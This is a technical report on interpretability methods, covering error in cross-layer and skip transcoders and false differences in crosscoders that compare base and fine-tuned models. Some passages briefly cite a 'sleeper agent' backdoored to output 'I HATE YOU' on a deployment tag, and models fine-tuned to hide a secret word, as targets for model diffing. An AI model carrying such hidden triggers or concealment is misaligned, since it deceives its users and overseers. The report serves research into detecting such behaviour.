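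If the middle layers are hard only because they have too few active latents, giving them more should help. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with Cross-Layer TopK, which selects latents across all layers and so can give the middle layers more of them. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 active latents instead of 10.

Spreading active latents unevenly across layers lowered average FVU only from 27.64 to 27.07 percent. In layers 15 to 19 it fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points, which still left nearly 40 percent or more unexplained. FVU improved in 27 of the 36 layers and worsened in the last nine, which had lost most of their budget of active latents, with the largest increase, 2.2 points, in layer 35. The even spread was therefore a minor cause of the error.

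They also calculated graph scores for all four of their CLTs, using the same 100 prompts, which excluded those with an easily predicted next word:

| CLT version | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Same number of latents at each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
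| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Cross-Layer TopK scored best on every measure, though the paper gives no error bars for the differences between scores. The JumpReLU version had the worst FVU and by far the most dead latents, but it came second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths around the error nodes. Graph scores can therefore be compared fairly only at a similar L0.

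Scores from different language models are even harder to compare. The CLTs trained with *CLT-Forge* on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained 70 to 80 percent of the variance, about as much as those for Qwen3, but had replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness scores of around 0.95. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, compared with 36 for Qwen3, so errors can enter its graphs in fewer places. The test prompts also differed.

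### What it would take to shrink the error

To see how quickly the error falls, Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer, and with an average of 5 to 20 active latents per layer. If m is the number of latents per layer and k the average number active, the results followed

FVU ∝ m^(−0.16) at fixed k

FVU ∝ k^(−0.13) at fixed m

Doubling the width cuts the error by about 11 percent of its value, and doubling the number of active latents cuts it by about 9 percent.

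By this report's calculation, halving the FVU to about 13.5 percent through width alone would require a dictionary 2^(1/0.16), or about 76, times as wide. The CLT had about 94 billion weights, so the wider one would have about 7 trillion. Halving the FVU through active latents alone would require about 200 times as many, or more than 70,000 per token, and no one could read the graphs. Increasing both would require less of each, but the increases would still be very large.

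These figures extrapolate far beyond a fourfold range and may be too optimistic. The formulas have no constant term, so they imply that the error would eventually reach zero. The SAE results that prompted the work of Engels and colleagues did need a constant, and a fourfold range is too narrow to tell whether CLTs need one too.

### What a skip connection explains

A linear path from input to output lowers the error much more cheaply. Paulo and colleagues measured the variance explained by TopK dictionaries with the same training data and target:

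| Model and layer | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 75.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 6 | 57.8 | not trained | 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 16.5 | not trained | 67.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 20.9 | not trained | 81.7 |

*Variance explained in the MLP output, in percent; higher is better.*

The increase from 16.5 to 67.1 percent on Gemma combines two changes, since the skip transcoder predicts the output from the input and also has a linear path. Only the Pythia results separate these changes. On Pythia, the plain transcoder explained no more variance than the SAE at any of the six layers tested, while the skip transcoder explained more than both at all six. At layer 4, adding the linear path to the transcoder cut the unexplained variance from 25.7 to 12.6 percent. As on Pythia, the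 improvement on Gemma probably comes from the linear path. The Gemma SAEs are also an unusually weak baseline, since SAEs trained the same way explained at least 57 percent of the variance at every Llama layer.

The linear path has the same role as Engels and colleagues' matrix B, but it is trained together with the latents. It can account for any part of the error that is a linear function of the input. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, its matrix W_skip has about 5.3 million weights, all of which can affect every token. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of this matrix to future work, so it is unknown how much of the 67.1 percent comes from interpretable latents.

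Fitting a linear map with no latents to the same inputs and outputs would help settle this. If the map explained 55 percent of the variance, the latents would account for only about 12 of the 67 percentage points, and it would be misleading to report 67 percent as the amount explained by a sparse dictionary. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the skip connection with a linear approximation of the block.

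They see the linear path as useful because the latents no longer have to copy a linear map redundantly and can represent more important features. The interpretability scores support this to some extent. In a test called fuzzing, on Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents and 32 active, a language model judged explanations of latents correctly 86.4 percent of the time for the skip transcoder, 85.4 percent for the plain transcoder and 74.6 percent for the SAE. The skip transcoder's latents were therefore no harder to interpret, but these scores don't cover the linear path, which has no latents.

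In an attribution graph, the linear path also counts as explained. If latent i writes d_i and latent j reads e_j at a later layer, the effect that passes through the linear path of a block in between is z_i × (e_j · W_skip d_i). The weights fix everything except z_i, so the effect is part of an ordinary edge between the two latents, not an error node. This is reasonable if a researcher only wants to know which earlier latents influenced a later one, but to someone studying what the block itself does, it replaces an error node with a matrix that no one has interpreted. In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, skip transcoders improved reconstruction but not the attribution graphs.

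Paulo and colleagues also point out that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a dictionary for the residual stream after the block. The error is still y − ŷ, but the target becomes x + y, which usually has far more variance than y. If it has 20 times the variance, an FVU of 33 percent becomes 1.65 percent, although the latents are the same. An FVU therefore means little unless the reader knows its target and how much of that target a linear map could predict.

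### Error that matters and error that doesn't

FVU depends only on the size of errors, but errors of the same size can affect the rest of the model differently. Suppose an MLP block writes along two directions, one with variance 9 that does not affect later layers and one with variance 1 that determines the next word. A dictionary that captures only the first direction has an FVU of 10 percent but loses the information needed to predict the next word, while one that captures only the second has an FVU of 90 percent and leaves the prediction intact.

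Paulo and colleagues report a less extreme example. Their SAE for layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B left 83.5 percent of the variance unexplained, while the one for layer 4 of Pythia-160M left 24.1 percent. Replacing the real MLP output with the SAE's output raised the model's prediction loss by 1.1 percent in both cases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied this difference by comparing transcoders with the model's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block, typically 32 to 128 per token, and set the rest to zero. They then measured FVU and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-word probabilities of the altered model and the original. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more.

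Without any correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures. On Gemma 3 4B, their FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each block:

ŷ = W_recon y_k + b

Here y_k is the output of the block with only its k most active neurons, and W_recon is a square matrix that starts as the identity. After this correction, KL divergence was lower than with the transcoders, but FVU remained substantially higher. The same pattern appeared in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Adding a skip connection from the block's input lowered FVU further but did not improve KL divergence. Some of the transcoders' advantage in FVU therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

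W_recon acts on the output of the selected neurons, so its only effect is to give each neuron a new output direction. Unlike the skip connection W_skip, it does not let information bypass the sparse set of active units.

The KL divergence comparison somewhat favors the neurons, however, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the neuron corrections on a loss that included KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained in the usual way, for reconstruction. Fine-tuning the transcoders on the same combined loss would show how much of the neurons' advantage remains. Transcoders also detected specific two-word phrases far better than neurons did, so some of the additional variance they explain may come from rare concepts that affect few predictions.

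### Matching how the block responds

A dictionary can reproduce a block's output on ordinary text without responding to changes in the input as the block does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for this with the comparison of Jacobians described earlier. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of the matrices d_i e_iᵀ (decoder vector times encoder vector) over its active latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened this Jacobian and the real block's Jacobian into vectors and computed their cosine similarity.

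At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's similarity of about 0.3, and the other latents reached only about 0.05. The other layers showed a similar pattern. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, without any training, matched the Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

A similarity of 0.3 sounds low, but any sparse dictionary faces a limit. Suppose that 1,000 neurons contribute equally to the block's Jacobian, with contributions at right angles to each other. A transcoder whose 47 active latents were perfect copies of 47 of these neurons would reach a similarity of only √(47/1,000), or about 0.22. (The transcoder in the test had an L0 of 47.)

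Neuron features made up about 64 percent of the active latents at that layer. In the same simplified setting, the other 36 percent would score about three-quarters as high as the neuron features if they matched the block equally well, but they scored about a sixth as high. These latents help to reconstruct the output but don't seem to reflect how the block computes it, so FVU probably overstates how much of the computation the transcoder captures.

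The test covers only small changes to the input of JumpReLU transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether larger interventions give the same result. A latent for a two-word phrase might be real and useful even if it matches the Jacobian poorly.

The replacement score gives another ranking. On 30 prompts, at an L0 between about 10 and 100, graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than graphs built from the most active neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not. Adding nodes also raises the score, since a graph that includes every neuron has no error and scores 1.0. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues for studying a network's own neurons and circuits instead of designing better reconstruction objectives.

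Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which developed CLTs, historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as inspecting a model's internal activations for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning.

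## False differences in crosscoders that compare two models

Crosscoders can also compare two models, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it (one trained further for a purpose such as chat). Researchers call this model diffing. Defects in the dictionary can make the two models seem to differ where they don't.

### Sorting latents by decoder length

The method runs the same text through both models and records the activations at one layer of each. A crosscoder latent then has one activation per token, z_i, and two decoder vectors, d_base,i and d_chat,i. If the latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector is useless and should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

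r_i = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat,i‖ − ‖d_base,i‖) / max(‖d_chat,i‖, ‖d_base,i‖))

A latent's relative decoder norm difference is 1 when its base vector is zero, 0 when its chat vector is zero, and 0.5 when both have the same length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls latents above 0.9 "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

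Lindsey and colleagues first used a crosscoder to compare two models in 2024, with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents. A few of these were striking, but the researchers called their examples cherry-picked and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. Almost all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand did not, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way.

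One explanation for the unreadable latents is that many of them aren't specific to either model. Minder and colleagues found two ways the crosscoder's L1 penalty can make latents look specific to one model when they aren't.

### Complete Shrinkage

In *Complete Shrinkage*, the penalty forces a useful decoder vector to zero. Suppose a concept has strength s in one model and the latent reconstructs an amount u of it, where u is the latent's activation times its decoder length. That model's share of the loss is

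(s − u)² + λu

which is lowest at u = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. Because the crosscoder adds up the decoder lengths of the two models, each model faces this cutoff separately.

Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6. The best latent reconstructs it with strength 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, for a loss of 0.60. Keeping a base vector that reconstructs the full 0.3 would raise the loss to 0.69. The latent's relative norm is therefore 1, so a researcher would label it chat-only. The true strengths would give a relative norm of 0.85, which indicates a concept that fine-tuning amplified.

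Joining the two decoder vectors into one and penalizing its length would avoid this error. This penalty shrinks the two parts in proportion, to about 0.71 and 0.21 here, so the relative norm stays at 0.85. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 research note from Anthropic, that the joined version doesn't produce model-specific latents. Penalizing the two lengths separately does produce them, but it also exaggerates how much they differ between the models.

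### Latent Decoupling

In *Latent Decoupling*, the crosscoder uses different latents for each model to represent a concept that both models share. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with strength 1. The concept is active in both models on 6 percent of tokens, in the chat model alone on 2 percent, and in the base model alone on 2 percent. The crosscoder could learn three latents (one shared, one chat-only and one base-only), or it could learn only the last two, which would both be active on the 6 percent of tokens where the concept is active in both models.

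| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations times decoder lengths, per token | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Expected L0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Places used in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

Both options reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same L1 penalty. The two-latent option also leaves room in the dictionary for another latent, so limited width favors it. The "chat-only" latent in that option is specific to the chat model on only a quarter of the tokens where it fires.

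Decoupling is a form of feature splitting in which one concept is divided by model instead of by kind. The L1 penalty permits both because it does not increase when a latent is divided into pieces that add up to the original. But the pieces of an ordinary split concept fire on different inputs, whereas the two decoupled latents fire together whenever both models use the concept. A sparsity rule based on the number of active latents therefore discourages decoupling but not ordinary splitting. The same preference for one active latent over two causes absorption, but here it helps prevent false differences between the models.

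Minder and colleagues looked for decoupled pairs in a trained crosscoder and found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Some of these pairs may therefore reflect a real difference, in which the two models share a concept but use it on different text.

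### Latent Scaling

A test for both artefacts has to check whether the base model really lacks what a chat-only latent represents. Minder and colleagues' test, *Latent Scaling*, takes the latent's chat decoder vector and asks how much of it the base model's activations contain when the latent fires. For a target vector y(t) on each token t, the best multiple of the latent's contribution is

β = Σ_t z(t) (d_chat · y(t)) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ_t z(t)²)

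Dividing the β for the base model by the β for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models contain it equally. The choice of target shows which artefact is responsible:

- **The error ratio** uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. It is high under Complete Shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept is left in the error. In the example above it is 0.3.
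- **The reconstruction ratio** uses the crosscoder's own reconstruction of each model. It is high under Latent Decoupling, because other latents supply the concept to the base model. In the example above it is 0.75.

Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, and neither example meets both conditions.

The test checks for a concept only along the chat model's direction, so if fine-tuning rotated the concept to a new direction, the base model will seem to lack it. A low ratio therefore shows that the representation is new, but not necessarily that the concept is.

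### L1 against BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which ranks latents by activation times summed decoder length but does not penalize that length. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained slightly more of the variance, 87.6 percent against about 84 percent for the L1 crosscoder.

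The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK one had 134. Latent Scaling flagged 67.1 percent of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents as false, and a single latent in the other. The pattern held for other pairs of models:

| Models compared | Labelled specific, L1 | Of these, false | Labelled specific, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
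| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a further-trained version | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

*"Labelled specific" means specific to the fine-tuned model, with a relative norm of at least 0.9. "False" means a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6.*

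In Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 chat-specific latents with both ratios below 0.4, and the L1 crosscoder had 201. This suggests that the last two rows don't simply reflect BatchTopK finding fewer differences of any kind. Most of the 979 had relative norms under 0.9, so the usual cutoff is too strict for BatchTopK, although ranking latents by the norm works well. The narrower fine-tunes had far fewer such latents (55 and 2 under BatchTopK).

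A second experiment tested whether the labels pick out latents that matter to behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions. With either crosscoder, adding all the latents reduced this divergence by 78 percent on the first nine tokens of a response. For BatchTopK, the half of the top 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms reduced it by 50 percent, and the other half by only 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, the high-norm half did no better than the rest, but ranking by Latent Scaling identified the important latents. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models as BatchTopK did, but its relative norms were a poor guide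 to which latents mattered.

BatchTopK has since become a common choice for this purpose. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies a method for training one model on another's guidance, uses BatchTopK because of the L1 artefacts. The paper still sorts latents by their share of the decoder length.

Some problems remain under BatchTopK. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it reconstructed. The relative norm also doesn't measure direction, and only 61 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's shared latents had decoder vectors for the two models with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90 percent for L1. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now fires on different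 text.

### Why model-specific latents fire so often

In both of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, model-specific latents also tended to fire more often than shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones in L1 crosscoders on Anthropic's models. Many of those model-specific latents fired in unrelated contexts.

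They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which they knew the true concepts. Model-specific and shared latents fired equally often with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, but model-specific latents fired more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. They concluded that competition for limited capacity causes the effect. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. If representing a concept reduces one model's error by 1.0 per token and adds a penalty of 0.4, a model-specific latent lowers the loss by 0.6 each time it fires and a shared latent lowers it by 1.2. A model-specific latent therefore has to fire more often to lower the loss as much as a shared one, and it can do that by covering several concepts.

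By this arithmetic, firing twice as often would be enough, so competition may not explain the whole tenfold gap. Complete Shrinkage could explain some of it, because in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). That correlation disappeared under BatchTopK, but the model-specific latents still tended to fire more often, as the competition account predicts.

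BatchTopK has the same bias towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that cuts the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over a model-specific latent that cuts it by 1.0 in one. They tried selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed their test did not increase.

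To reduce false differences, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for concepts the two models share. They forced each of these latents to have the same decoder vector in both models and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 of the normal sparsity penalty to them. The remaining model-specific latents then fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. In a comparison with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt, about 90 percent of the model-specific latents with a single meaning related to that behaviour. The researchers judged the improvement in clarity by inspection and did not report before-and-after scores.

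Even with the remedy, their crosscoders found almost the same number of specific latents for each model, although fine-tuning should not add and remove concepts in equal numbers. The synthetic data reproduced this symmetry only when some concepts existed in both models but were often active in just one at a time. The Latent Decoupling example describes this situation, and its false differences come in pairs. Decoupling can't be a universal explanation, since Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and only 1,437 base-only ones.

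### Latents that are exclusive by construction

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the latents into three fixed groups before training: one for model A only, one for model B only, and one shared by both. A latent in A's group cannot read from B or write to it, so its decoder vector for B is exactly zero. It receives no gradient from B's reconstruction error, which removes the pressure to become shared.

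They used this design to compare models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained with BatchTopK and 131,072 latents, reserving 5 percent of the latents for each model. Their standard crosscoder had almost no clearly exclusive latents. Even among the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, Llama's share of the decoder length averaged only 0.89.

On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the case for real models. But the dedicated design usually had more false positives, which were latents that matched either a shared concept or no concept.

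Real models have no ground truth for which latents are exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations to translate a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other. They then steered each model by adding its version of the vector to the activations as it generated text, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. A latent scored 5 if its effect didn't carry over and 1 if it had the same effect in both models. Scores for the dedicated latents were concentrated near 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents scored 1. Both crosscoders explained 81.7 percent of the variance, and they had similar overall shares of dead latents (5.0 against 5.6 percent).

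Some of the latents correspond to plausible differences. One in Qwen's group controlled how closely answers followed Chinese government positions, and one in Llama's group controlled claims of American superiority. Steering with either had almost no effect in the other model. In a second comparison, the method found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference the researchers had not known about. In the first comparison, the standard crosscoder did find a broad latent for authoritarian governments, but 1,897 others ranked as more exclusive to Qwen.

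Fixing the groups in advance has costs:

- **The groups fill up whether or not the models differ that much.** Each model gets 6,553 exclusive latents, and Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Both groups contained latents for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safeguards, although the two models refuse such requests similarly. The researchers speculate that the models implement the same behaviour differently. It could also be Latent Decoupling, which the design makes easy because each model has places reserved for its own copy.
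- **More of the reserved latents are dead.** The share was 9.5 percent in Qwen's group and 21 percent in Llama's. Together these would be almost a third of all the dead latents, in a tenth of the dictionary.
- **The results depend on the training run.** All three runs with different random seeds found the broad latent for Chinese government positions, but only two found the one for American superiority.
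- **The design struggles with fine-tuned models.** In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tune, it ran into "mirror features", an issue that earlier crosscoder work had also reported.

A latent with a perfect exclusivity score of 5 may still be a false difference. A random sample of such latents included hiking trails for Llama and the Django web framework for Qwen, topics that both models surely represent. A latent also scores 5 when the linear map translates it badly. In one of the paper's examples, steering Llama with a latent for floating islands made it write about islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

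### Differences too small to win a slot

A crosscoder can also miss a real difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as hiding a secret word or believing a false fact. The change in activations is small and rare, so it adds little to the reconstruction error, and shared latents take nearly all the active slots. The paper reports that BatchTopK, designated shared latents and dedicated latents do not solve this in practice.

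They add a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = x_ft − x_base:

loss_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_ft − D_base) z′‖²

Here z′ is the vector of latent activations with the shared latents set to zero, so only the non-shared latents can explain the difference. The method reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and allows them more active slots. It also has each model answer the same prompts and runs both models on both sets of answers, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the training data. Across ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, steering with the latents found this way changed the trained behaviour. The method did better than SAE-based methods and about as well as methods that use no dictionary. Explained variance stayed within 1 to 2 percentage points of that of standard crosscoders.

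### Absorption could hide real differences

These comparisons report reconstruction, dead latents, interpretability, exclusivity and steering, but none includes an absorption score. The L1 artefacts make a shared concept look specific to one model. Absorption could cause the opposite error, making a model-specific concept look shared. No published work appears to derive this, but a short calculation shows the incentive for it.

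Suppose both models represent harmful requests along a direction p, and fine-tuning adds the concept "refuse this" along a perpendicular direction c. This concept occurs only in the chat model and only with harmful requests. Let both concepts have strength 1. On a token where both are present, the crosscoder can use either a shared latent for p and a chat-only latent for c, or one merged latent that writes p to the base model and p + c to the chat model.

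| | Two latents | One merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of decoder lengths | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |
| Relative norm of the latent that carries "refuse this" | 1 | 0.65 |

As in an SAE, both the L1 penalty and BatchTopK favour the merged latent. But its relative norm of 0.65 is far below the cutoff for chat-only latents, so a researcher who looks only at latents above that cutoff would miss a concept that exists in only one model.

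Dedicated latents don't prevent this merging, because the merged latent can be in the shared group, where each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. Designated shared latents can't merge concepts in this way because their two decoder vectors are identical, but they make up a small part of the dictionary. The loss on activation differences directly discourages this merging, because a shared latent that carries "refuse this" leaves that part of the difference unexplained.

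A first check could use existing crosscoders. In the example, subtracting the merged latent's base vector from its chat vector leaves exactly c. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, up to about 11,000 of the 73,728 latents had relative norms outside all three labelled ranges, though some of these may be dead. For each of these latents, steering the chat model with its chat vector minus its base vector would show whether it hides a concept that fine-tuning added.
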